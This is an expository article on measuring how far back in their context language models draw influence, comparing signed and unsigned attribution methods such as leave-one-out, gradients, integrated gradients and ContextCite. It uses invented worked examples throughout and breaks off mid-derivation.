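# How language models use context at different distances: signed and unsigned attribution

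## Context, distance and influence in a language model

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use large models of this kind to write one word at a time, adding each chosen word to the text before predicting the next. The text available for a prediction is the model's context. It can be hundreds of thousands of words long, and a word near its start may affect the prediction less than a word near its end. This matters when a user gives an instruction once and then carries on a very long conversation. Researchers measure the effect of earlier text with signed scores, which record whether a word raised or lowered the probability of what came next, and unsigned scores, which record only how much the prediction changed.

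A novel might introduce a woman named Ilse as the village beekeeper and, seven or eight pages later, include the sentence "Before she went out, Ilse put on her veil." The word "veil" seems natural to a reader who remembers her profession, but one who has forgotten it expects a coat.

### Tokens, nats and perplexity

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that most English tokens correspond roughly to words. Words in other languages are split more, and they give the example of a 12-word German sentence that becomes 27 tokens. For any context, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. After "Ilse put on her" it might give "veil" 0.20 and "coat" 0.15, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. (All the figures for this novel are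 invented.) The target is the token whose probability we want to explain, here "veil".

Suppose someone deletes the line about beekeeping, runs the model again, and the probability of "veil" drops from 0.20 to 0.02. Researchers usually measure such a change on a logarithmic scale, in units called nats if the logarithms are natural. The natural logarithm of 0.20 is −1.61 and that of 0.02 is −3.91, so the line had raised the log-probability of "veil" by 2.30 nats. A tenfold rise is always 2.30 nats, whether it starts from 0.02 or from 0.0002. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-probability of the passage is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

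The log-loss of a token is its log-probability with the sign reversed. For "veil", it is 1.61 nats when the beekeeping line is present. A model's perplexity on a text is the exponential of its average log-loss per token, so lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is the effective number of options the model is choosing among. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any sequence. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue".

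The same benefit can look different in perplexity and in nats. The textbook compares three simple models on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Perplexity is 962 for the model that uses no preceding words, 170 for the one that uses one, and 109 for the one that uses two. The second word of context therefore lowers perplexity by about a thirteenth as much as the first (61 points against 792). Measured in nats, its benefit is about a quarter of the first word's (0.44 against 1.73). A curve of benefit against distance can therefore change shape with the scale.

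Averages also hide rare events. Suppose a chapter contains 3,000 predictions and the beekeeping line affects only one of them, making the correct word ten times as likely. That gain of 2.30 nats lowers the chapter's mean log-loss by less than a thousandth of a nat. A perplexity of 20 would fall to about 19.98, a change too small to notice.

### How earlier text reaches the prediction

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which can number from about a dozen to more than a hundred. Within a layer, only attention carries information from one position in the text to another. Jurafsky and Martin, in the 2025 draft of their textbook, describe attention as essentially a weighted sum.

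The calculation at a position *i* goes as follows. The layer computes a query vector from the current vector at *i*, and a key vector and a value vector from the current vector at every position *j* up to and including *i*. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score for how well the two match, and scales the scores down by a constant. A function called the softmax then converts them into positive weights α that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

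output at *i* = Σ α(*i*, *j*) · value(*j*), over all *j* ≤ *i*

After one more matrix multiplication, the layer adds this output to the vector at *i*. Later positions get no weight, so information flows only forward through the text. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own learned parameters. After the top layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

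The sum has no limit on distance. It includes the word "beekeeper", 3,000 tokens back, as well as the word just before the gap, though the weight on "beekeeper" may be tiny. Information from "beekeeper" can also arrive indirectly. The name "Ilse" recurs every page or so, and each time a lower layer can copy something about her profession into the vector at her name. When the model predicts "veil", a higher layer at the position of "her" can then pick up the profession from the "Ilse" three positions earlier. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) makes this distinction between a direct path, on which a late position draws on the original text, and relay through the tokens in between. Because of relay, attention mostly to nearby positions is poor evidence that only nearby text matters. Distance here always means the number of tokens between the earlier token and the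 prediction, whatever route the information took.

### Availability, influence and improvement

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists a window of one million tokens on its product page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. At that rate, 3,000 tokens are seven or eight pages, so the line about Ilse's profession is well within the window. This establishes only that the line could affect the prediction.

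An experiment can test whether a word in the context window influences a prediction. If replacing "beekeeper" with "baker" leaves the probabilities after "put on her" unchanged, the word had no influence on that prediction, even though it was in the window. Xiang compares such a word to a remark about the weather at the start of a long conversation, which nobody takes back but which stops mattering after a while.

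A mention can also lack influence because nearer words already supply most of what it would add. For example, Ilse's profession may add little if the paragraph just before the target mentions her hives. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, give a similar warning about their method, which extends the context backwards one token at a time. A high score means that a token adds something given the text that follows it, not that the token would be informative by itself.

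Context can influence a prediction without improving it. The beekeeping line improves the prediction if it raises the probability of the token that comes next in the novel. Suppose the novel's next words are "put on her coat", and the line cuts the probability of "coat" from 0.30 to 0.15, since beekeepers put on veils. The line then has a large influence but makes the prediction worse by 0.69 nats. If the line instead moves probability from "scarf" to "gloves" and leaves the probability of "coat" unchanged, log-loss does not change, because it depends only on the probability of the true next token. For this reason, Cífka and Liutkus also compare the model's whole output distribution under a short context with the one under the longest context.

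A signed score records the "veil" case as a gain of 2.30 nats and the "coat" case as a loss of 0.69 nats, while an unsigned score counts both as changes without distinguishing their direction.

### Distance profiles

A distance profile is a curve of influence against distance. To draw one, a researcher measures influence on many targets in many texts and averages the results at each distance. The researcher can measure influence by altering single tokens, or by lengthening the context in steps and dividing the benefit of each step by the number of tokens it added. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, uses the second method. Going from 512 to 1,024 tokens of context adds 512 tokens, so the per-token gain is the drop in perplexity divided by 512. Barenholtz assigns this gain to a distance of about 724 tokens, the geometric mean of the two lengths.

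Influence often declines with distance in one of two ways. One is exponential decay, in which influence falls by the same factor over every fixed number of tokens. If it halves every 100 tokens, it falls to about a thousandth after 1,000 tokens and about a billionth after 3,000. The decay has a characteristic scale, here 100 tokens, and influence is negligible beyond about a dozen times that distance.

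Under power-law decay, multiplying the distance by a given number always divides the influence by the same factor. The formula is *d* to the power −*a*, where *d* is the distance and *a* is the decay exponent. A larger *a* means faster decay. With *a* = 1 the profile is 1/*d*, so doubling the distance halves the influence. A token 3,000 back is 300 times as far away as a token 10 back and has one three-hundredth of its influence, which is small but far more than a billionth. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −*a*.

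Over short distances, though, an exponential can decay more slowly than 1/*d*. From 10 to 100 tokens back, influence falls to 54% of its initial value under the exponential just described and to 10% under 1/*d*. The exponential drops close to zero only at longer range, so measurements that stop at around a hundred tokens may provide little information about the tail.

Influence per token also doesn't account for the number of tokens at each distance. The band from 10 to 100 tokens back holds 90 tokens, and the band from 100 to 1,000 holds 900. Under 1/*d* decay, tokens in the farther band have on average a tenth of the influence, but there are ten times as many, so the two effects offset each other almost exactly. The sum of 1/*d* is 2.26 for distances 11 to 100 and 2.30 for distances 101 to 1,000. Both are close to the natural logarithm of 10, which is the area under the curve 1/*d* over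 any tenfold stretch. The next band, from 1,000 to 10,000, also sums to 2.30. "Beekeeper" is in that band, and its share is 1/3,000, or about one part in 7,000 of the band's total.

For other exponents, as Barenholtz points out, the total in a tenfold band scales with distance as *d* to the power 1 − *a*. The table below gives each band's total, relative to the same profile's total for 10–100 tokens, for three power laws and for the exponential that halves every 100 tokens.

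| Profile | One token at 3,000, relative to one at 10 | Band 10–100 | Band 100–1,000 | Band 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, halving every 100 tokens | 0.000000001 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.002 |
| Power law, *a* = 0.5 | 0.058 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Power law, *a* = 1 | 0.0033 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Power law, *a* = 2 | 0.000011 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.011 |

When the decay exponent is above 1, nearby text holds most of the total influence however long the context grows. Distant text eventually outweighs nearby text when the exponent is below 1, even though each distant token still has very little influence. A modest error in the measured exponent, such as 0.8 for a true value of 1.2, would therefore reverse the conclusion about where most of the influence lies.

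All these totals treat influence as a positive amount. If the scores are signed, some tokens in a band push the target up and others push it down, so the band's total can be far smaller than the sum of the scores' absolute values.

Published measurements disagree about how much distant text matters. Some show little effect. Cífka and Liutkus, for example, found that most of the benefit of context comes from the nearest few hundred tokens. Others show a long tail. *How Token Influence Decays with Distance* (2026), for example, reports that sensitivity to earlier tokens falls roughly as a power law. The two groups of measures often differ in whether they keep the sign of each token's effect. Distant tokens may raise the probability of the right word in some places and lower it in others, in which case a signed average would be near zero and hide these effects. Distant text could also change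 the output but mostly fail to improve it.

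## How attribution methods score a token, with and without a sign

An attribution method takes a model and a target and scores each token in the context. Some methods remove tokens and run the model again. Others use gradients inside the network, which takes much less compute. Both approaches have signed and unsigned versions.

### Removing a token

The most direct signed score is the leave-one-out change, the same subtraction that gave the beekeeping line its 2.30 nats:

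score of token *i* = log *p*(target | full context) − log *p*(target | context without token *i*)

The absolute value of this number is an unsigned score.

A divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with and without the token. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the distribution with the token and *q* the distribution without it, then

KL = Σ *p*(*w*) · log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)], over all possible next tokens *w*

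It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it is unsigned too.

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) discusses a sentence that begins "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", after which the paper's model predicts "are". The plural "companies" requires "are", but "U.S." and "Europe" are singular and could make the model favour "is". The table below gives scores for four of the words. Its figures are invented and assume a model with only four possible next words, with probabilities of 0.40 for "are", 0.35 for "face", 0.20 for "have" and 0.05 for "is". In each row, a neutral placeholder replaces one word.

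| Word replaced | New probabilities (are / face / have / is) | Signed change (nats) | Absolute change (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| companies | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.50 | +1.39 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| wanting | 0.40 / 0.15 / 0.40 / 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 0.50 / 0.28 / 0.20 / 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| U.S. | 0.44 / 0.32 / 0.20 / 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

Only the signed column shows that "Europe" lowered the probability of "are". The effect of "wanting" appears only in the divergence, because it moves probability from "have" to "face" without changing the probability of "are".

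These scores depend on what replaces the word. If the researcher had replaced "Europe" with "Asia", another singular noun, the change would probably have been close to zero. A plural such as "markets" might have made "are" even more likely, which would have made the score for "Europe" more negative.

Deleting a word outright can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference*, warn that erasing words also produces inputs unlike the training data, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the word mattered. These effects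 can raise or lower a signed score, but they tend to inflate an unsigned one.

Repetition causes the opposite error. If a text mentions Ilse's bees twice, each mention can score zero because the other remains when it is deleted, even if deleting both would make "veil" very unlikely. Long texts often repeat information, so leave-one-out scores can understate the combined contribution of distant text.

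The method is also slow. It needs one run of the model for the full context and another for each part removed (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*). Scoring every token of a 100,000-token context would take 100,001 runs.

### Gradients and the choice between a sum and a norm

Gradients give a score for every token from one forward and one backward pass through the network. A token's embedding is the vector that represents it at the input. The gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to that embedding is a list of slopes, one for each number in the vector. Each slope is the rate at which the log-probability changes when that number increases slightly.

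An embedding can have thousands of numbers, so the researcher has to combine thousands of slopes into one score. Gradient times input multiplies each slope *g* by the embedding's own number *x* in that dimension and adds up the products:

gradient times input = Σ *g*(*k*) · *x*(*k*), over all dimensions *k*

The result is signed. For a perfectly linear model, it would equal the change in log-probability from replacing the embedding with zeros. The gradient norm leaves out the embedding and takes the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative:

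gradient norm = √ Σ *g*(*k*)²

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. If "companies" has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.6, 0.2), its gradient times input is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 and its gradient norm is 0.63. If "Europe" has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (0.4, −0.5), its gradient times input is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and its gradient norm is 0.64. The two words have nearly the same norm, but their sums have opposite signs. The sum also loses information, because the two products for "Europe" partly cancel.

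Ding and Koehn rejected norms because a norm cannot be negative and so cannot show that a word counts against the prediction, which their test requires. The test divides the nouns before a verb into cues, which agree with the verb in number, and attractors, which do not. A method passes if its highest-scoring noun is a cue when the model picks the correct number, or an attractor when the model picks the wrong one. A similar test uses "he" and "she" in documents of several hundred words.

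SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. With SmoothGrad on a 16-layer transformer, the signed sum passed in 84% of newspaper sentences and the unsigned norm in 59%. On the longer documents, the figures were 96% and 53%. With plain gradients, the norm did slightly better than the sum on the newspaper sentences, at 60% against 55%. The sign was therefore far more useful on those sentences once averaging had removed some of the noise.

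Zaman and Belinkov's results favour the norm. They gave multilingual models the same sentences in two languages, matched the translated words, and checked whether a method ranked them similarly in both. For gradient times input, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the norm over dimensions and 0.06 with the mean. (The mean is the sum divided by a constant, so it ranks words in the same order.) The models they tested were classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, not models that predict the next token. A norm might also do well on this test just by reflecting fixed traits of words, such as how much content they carry. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found gradient times input less effective than the gradient norm, and they tested chat models.

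A norm may therefore be better for locating influential tokens, even though it cannot show whether they support or oppose the target. Signed gradient scores may get this direction wrong much of the time. This matters for studies of distance because random sign errors would pull the average score at a given distance towards zero, even if every token there supported the target.

### Jacobian Scopes

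Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, generalise the gradient norm. Just before a model computes its probabilities, it holds a final vector *y*. The Jacobian *J* of a token is the table of slopes that relates every number in the token's embedding to every number in *y*. The researcher picks a direction *v* in the space of *y* that corresponds to some property of the prediction, and the token's score is

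influence = ‖*v*ᵀ*J*‖

This is the furthest that a tiny nudge to the embedding can move *y* along *v*, for each unit of nudge. There are three versions:

- The Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the target's logit, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability.
- The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement changes the whole output distribution most, as measured by KL divergence.
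- The Temperature Scope uses the direction of *y* itself, whose length controls how sharply the distribution peaks.

The Fisher and Temperature Scopes do not need a target, so they suit tasks like translation, where several next words may be equally good and choosing one to base the score on would be arbitrary.

The Fisher Scope can't get a direction from the slope of the KL divergence, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope there is always zero. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change's size. The Fisher information matrix describes this growth and supplies the direction. The score applies only to small changes, and the model may respond quite differently to a large one, such as removing a word.

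### Scores that add up to a measured change

Suppose the log-probability of a target rises one for one with some input number until that number reaches 1, then stays flat. If the number is 3, the slope is zero, so gradient times input and the gradient norm are both zero. Yet resetting the number to 0 would lower the log-probability by 1 nat.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by averaging slopes along a path. The researcher chooses a baseline input *x*′, such as a vector of zeros, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input *x*. With *F* for the target's log-probability, the score of each input number is

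score(*k*) = (*x*(*k*) − *x*′(*k*)) · average of ∂*F*/∂*x*(*k*) along the line

In the flat-topped example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 1/3 and the distance travelled is 3, so the score is their product, 1, which is correct. Adding the scores over a token's embedding dimensions gives a signed score for the token.

The scores from integrated gradients sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. At each point on the line, the rate at which *F* changes is a sum with one term for each input number, equal to its slope times the total distance it travels. Adding up a number's terms along the line gives its score, so the scores together equal the total change in *F*. If the target has a probability of 0.40 with the real text and 0.05 with the baseline, the token scores add up to 2.08 nats.

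One weakness is that points along the line, such as the vector halfway between zero and the embedding of "companies", generally don't match any word's embedding. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its slopes there count as much as its slopes at the real text. In 2021, Sanyal and Ren adapted the path to the discrete set of real embeddings for language models. The scores also depend on the baseline, because each one describes a difference from it, and a different baseline can turn a positive score negative.

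Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the additive property without the path. Their method explains the log-probability of a fixed response, which can be many tokens long, in four steps:

1. Run the model on the real text and on a reference text, in which an end-of-sequence marker replaces every token under study. The difference in the response's log-probability is the effect to explain.
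2. For each operation inside the network, compare its inputs and outputs in the two runs and compute a secant slope, which is the change in output divided by the change in input. For the flat-topped example this is (1 − 0)/(3 − 0), or 1/3.
3. Carry these slopes backward from the log-probability to the embeddings, in the way that ordinary gradient calculations carry local slopes.
4. Multiply each embedding number's slope by its change between the two runs, and add up the products for each token.

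When an operation multiplies two quantities that both change, the method needs a rule for dividing the credit between them. In attention, suppose a token's weight is 0.2 in the reference run and 0.6 in the real one, while its value rises from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. DeltaTrace credits the value with its own change times the average weight (2 × 0.4 = 0.8) and the weight with its own change times the average value (0.4 × 2 = 0.8). The two shares add up to 1.6. Using local slopes from the real run alone would give 1.2 for each, a total of 2.4, which is more than the actual change.

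Because the shares add up exactly at every operation, the token scores add up to the measured effect of masking all the tokens together. The scores are in nats, and a researcher can sum them over a sentence or a passage. Liang and colleagues illustrate the signs with a passage that names both William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and a question about "the author of the play". Some words in the passage support the model's response and others oppose it.

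A DeltaTrace score differs from the effect of masking that token alone. If two mentions of Ilse's bees give the model the same information, leave-one-out may score each at zero, whereas DeltaTrace has to assign their joint effect somewhere. How it does so depends partly on the sharing rule. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but other rules give different scores with the same total, because completeness fixes only the sum. For example, scores of +5 and −4 add up to 1, as do scores of +1 and 0, but the first pair implies nine times as much influence once the signs are removed. Like erasure, the reference run also gives the model unusual input, since a long row of end-of-sequence markers is nothing like ordinary text.

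### Tests of reliability

The standard check on an attribution method is a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring tokens. If the scores are right, the target's log-probability should fall sharply. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues ran such a test on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), replacing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros. Their texts came from LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context, and from a set of German–English translations.

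The better of the Fisher and Temperature Scopes significantly beat the best existing method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, though the margins were often small. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on LAMBADA, the test score (more negative is better) was −1.32 for both Scopes, −1.28 for gradient times input and −0.26 for random deletion. Integrated gradients clearly beat gradient times input in only one combination and did clearly worse in about half, so completeness does not guarantee a good ranking.

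Unsigned scores with no target did surprisingly well on a test of one particular target. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the tokens that move the whole distribution are the ones its likely predictions depend on. If many of the most influential tokens had opposed the true next word, deleting them would have raised its probability. Most of the strongest influences in these passages were therefore probably supportive, though the result is weak evidence about the many weaker ones.

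Deletion tests are a poor check on negative scores. In the one that Liang and colleagues used for DeltaTrace, the evaluator masks tokens in 20 steps and records the response's log-probability after each, but does not let the recorded curve rise. Masking a token that opposed the response should raise the log-probability, so the test cannot confirm that a negative score was correct. Their test of whether DeltaTrace finds the relevant passages sets negative scores to zero.

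That second test does show what happens in long inputs full of irrelevant text, where the model has to retrieve hidden facts. The researcher checks how much of this evidence falls within the top-scoring 10% of tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It includes Cífka and Liutkus's context length probing and FlashTrace, an earlier method for multi-token responses.

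| Facts to retrieve | Masking parts separately | Context length probing | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 39% | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| 4 keys | 9% | 9% | 40% | 47% |
| 8 keys | 1% | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| 2 values of one key | 25% | 21% | 53% | 78% |
| 4 values of one key | 16% | 15% | 49% | 57% |
| 8 values of one key | 8% | 7% | 20% | 25% |

Choosing a tenth of the tokens at random would find about 10% of the evidence. With eight keys, DeltaTrace barely beats that, and masking parts separately does far worse. Some of the decline may come from the fixed budget, which stays at 10% of the tokens while the evidence grows. Even so, results on one or two hidden facts give little reason to trust any of these methods when dozens of distant passages each matter a little.

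Attribution methods can also be biased towards certain words or positions, regardless of what the task requires. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured both biases in two transformers, first on artificial, partly random data and then on natural text in which the models had to detect causal relations. Models that scored high on one bias scored low on the other. The study also found signs that anomalous explanations were more likely to be biased.

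If an attribution method favours late positions, its distance profile will fall with distance even for a model that uses every position equally. A method can also favour the start of the text. In one experiment with number sequences, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues saw raised Temperature Scope scores for the earliest tokens. They explained this by the "attention sink", a tendency of attention heads to place weight on the first tokens whatever they contain. Comparing the profile with leave-one-out changes for a sample of tokens at each distance would help to reveal such biases.

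Gradient-based scores can also differ greatly between models that behave alike. Ding and Koehn trained a 4-layer transformer to imitate their 16-layer one and compared the two models' scores on the "he" and "she" documents. The correlation between the scores was about 0.69 for SmoothGrad but only 0.22 for integrated gradients when the model chose the correct gender. Ding and Koehn advise researchers to test a method on the exact model they want to study.

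### Shortcuts for long contexts

Several methods approximate the effects of removal with far fewer runs, usually on the assumption that only a few parts of the context matter. They score sources, which are typically sentences. ContextCite drops each source with probability one half, records the probability of the response, and repeats this with new random choices, often only 32 times. It then fits a linear formula:

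log-odds of the response ≈ *b* + Σ *w*(*i*) · *v*(*i*)

Here *v*(*i*) is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if absent, and the log-odds are log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The weight *w*(*i*) is source *i*'s signed score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty shrinks every weight and sets the small ones to exactly zero.

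This works well when few sources matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because two sentences accounted for most of the effect. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, and only slowly with the total number of sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the relevant sources in news summaries and question answering, and found few for any one statement. But they counted a source as relevant only if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two (0.69 nats in log probability).

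Many small distant effects would fail that test and score zero. Suppose 100 distant sentences each add 0.03 to the log-odds of a response, and the penalty removes any weight below 0.05. All 100 would score zero, but deleting them together would lower the log-odds by 3, enough to take a probability from 0.95 to 0.49. Without the penalty, though, 32 runs would be far too few to estimate 100 small weights reliably.

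The best linear fit can also underestimate the effect of a fact that the context repeats many times. Suppose *n* sentences state the same fact and the model needs only one of them, so that losing them all lowers the log-odds by 1. A given copy then matters only when random deletion has removed all the others, and its weight in the fit is 1/2 to the power *n* − 1. Two copies get 1/2 each, which adds up to the correct total, whereas leave-one-out gives both copies zero. Ten copies get about 0.002 each, which adds up to only 0.02.

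ContextCite also fits less well when the sources are single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on each other too strongly for a linear formula to capture. Either explanation would be a problem for token-level distance profiles.

AT2, introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), reduces the computation further. It scores a source by weighting the attention it receives from each head by a learned coefficient. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model over 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run, and the results are about as good as fitting a new linear formula to each example. A plain average over heads did much worse on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. Attention weights are never negative, so a source can get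 a negative score only through heads with negative coefficients. The sign therefore reflects which heads attend to the source, and it may miss opposition that depends on what those heads pass on.

AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out. It reuses calculations for the text before each removed source, which leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding. It can also replace the large model with a smaller one from the same family. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88.

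The third shortcut is to score whole paragraphs first by removing each one, keep those with the highest scores, and score single sentences only within the shortened text. On HotpotQA, paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sums of their sentences' scores. Scoring paragraphs should help detect small effects, since twenty weak sentences that affect the response in the same direction can have a measurable combined effect. The pruning then discards most of this information because it keeps only the paragraphs with the highest signed scores. A paragraph that strongly opposes the response is among the first removed, and so is a paragraph whose sentences score +1.0 and −0.9, since its total is only 0.1.

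AttriBoT can run more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out when its shortcuts are combined. Liu and colleagues measure its accuracy by how well it recovers the sentences with exceptionally large scores, which suits someone who wants to know which sentence an answer came from. For a distance profile, the paragraph scores computed before pruning are more useful because they cover all of the distant text.

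## Why signed scores cancel and unsigned scores do not

If the two sentences of a paragraph score +1.0 and −0.9 nats, the paragraph's net effect is 0.1 nats. Its gross effect, the sum of the absolute values, is 1.9 nats. The net-to-gross ratio divides one by the other:

net-to-gross ratio = |Σ *s*(*i*)| / Σ |*s*(*i*)|

The ratio is 1 when all the scores have the same sign and 0 when the positive and negative scores balance exactly. Here it is about 0.05. Unsigned scores are never negative, so they cannot cancel. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a paper on finding which parts of a language model cause a given behaviour, uses one minus this ratio and calls it the cancellation ratio.

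Suppose 100 distant tokens each change the log-probability of a target by 0.01 nats. The gross effect is 1.0 nats whatever the signs are. The net effect is also 1.0 nats if every token raises the log-probability, but only about 0.1 nats in magnitude if the signs are random. This is because the products of different scores average to zero when the sum is squared, which leaves 100 squares of 0.0001 each. These add up to 0.01, and the square root of that is 0.1.

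With *n* scores of equal size and random signs, the ratio is therefore about 1/√*n*. It would be about 0.11 for the 90 tokens in the band from 10 to 100 tokens back, and about 0.01 for the 9,000 tokens in the band from 1,000 to 10,000. A signed total can shrink relative to an unsigned one at long range simply because there are more tokens there. But with even a modest imbalance in the signs, such as 60% of the tokens raising the target and 40% lowering it, the net effect is about 20% of the gross effect however many tokens there are.

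When the ratio is low, small errors in the scores can also cause a large error in the total. If each of the two sentence scores above is off by up to 1%, their sum can be off by up to 19%. Percentages of the total become hard to interpret as well. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, studied models that rate how similar two sentences are, and gave each pair of words a signed score so that the scores add up to the rating. The 5% of scores with the largest absolute values added up to 77% of the rating on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. For some sentences, their sum was negative.

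Cancellation also affects statements about distance. Suppose the nearest 500 tokens contribute +1.9 nats, while more distant tokens contribute +1.05 and −0.95. The nearest 500 then account for 95% of the net effect, although the distant tokens have a larger gross effect (2.0 nats versus 1.9).

### The stage at which the absolute value is taken

Computing a distance profile involves several sums, and positive and negative terms can cancel in each one. Gradient times input sums products over the dimensions of an embedding. The researcher may then add token scores over a span, such as a sentence, and average the results over many targets and documents.

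The table below gives invented products for the words "village beekeeper" and two targets from different pages of the novel, assuming two-dimensional embeddings.

| Target | "village", dimension 1 | "village", dimension 2 | "beekeeper", dimension 1 | "beekeeper", dimension 2 | Span total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| veil | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| coat | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

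The average influence of the span per target depends on when the researcher removes the signs:

| Absolute value of | Average influence |
|---|---|
| the average over targets | 0.05 |
| each span total | 0.15 |
| each token score | 0.45 |
| each product | 1.05 |

All four figures come from the same eight numbers, yet the largest is 21 times the smallest. Taking the absolute value earlier can never lower the result, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values.

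*Dimensions.* *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists studies that reduce a token's slopes to one score by using the plain mean, the mean absolute value or the length of the vector. In the plain mean, the slopes can cancel almost completely. If an embedding has 4,096 dimensions and the slopes have random signs and similar sizes, the net-to-gross ratio is about 1/64. The amount of cancellation between dimensions depends partly on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the coordinate system of the embeddings would change the individual products but not their sum. A small ratio therefore doesn't mean that the token has 4,096 opposing effects on the target.

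Cancellation between tokens is more meaningful, since a researcher can remove one token and keep another. The net effect of a span estimates what would happen if the whole span were removed, and the gross effect indicates how much its parts matter separately. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested a similar choice on the connections between components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences with the right name. They ranked the connections once by adding absolute scores over all positions, and once by adding signed scores over positions before taking the absolute value. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different parts of the data.

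That is a clear effect on the ranking, but we can't tell from it how much of the total influence the signed sums lost. The prompts were also short, and the scores were for internal connections rather than input tokens, so we can infer little from the result about cancellation over thousands of tokens.

Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect over many prompts. But when they estimate it, they take the absolute value for each prompt before averaging, because they found that effects in different prompts often cancel. A distance profile may average over thousands of targets across documents, so effects of opposite sign have many chances to cancel.

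Whether one averages or squares first can also change a decay exponent. Xiang put two different prompts before the same continuation and measured how the difference between the model's internal vectors shrank along the continuation. In the deeper layers of a trained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the exponent was 0.58–0.67 when he averaged the difference over several continuations before squaring it, and 0.52–0.57 when he squared first. The direction of the difference varied between continuations, so part of the difference cancelled in the average. In the untrained model the direction did not vary, and the two exponents agreed to within 0.01.

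Some cancellation happens within a single score, before its absolute value is taken. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can oppose each other. In one case that Kramár and colleagues examined, the direct effect was 12.2 times the size of the total. The indirect effect was therefore at least 11 times the total, so a 10% error in estimating it would be larger than the total. A gradient method can thus give such a component a score near zero by accident. Their method, GradDrop, reduces this risk by recomputing the score with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values.

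### Why the average gradient is zero at every distance

Gradients cancel completely across targets under one simple condition. This result and the next follow from textbook identities, but none of the studies discussed so far derives them for distance profiles.

Take a fixed context and one earlier token in it. Let *p*(*w*) be the model's probability for next token *w*, and let *g*(*w*) be the gradient of log *p*(*w*) with respect to the earlier token's embedding. Now draw the target at random from the model's own distribution. The average gradient is

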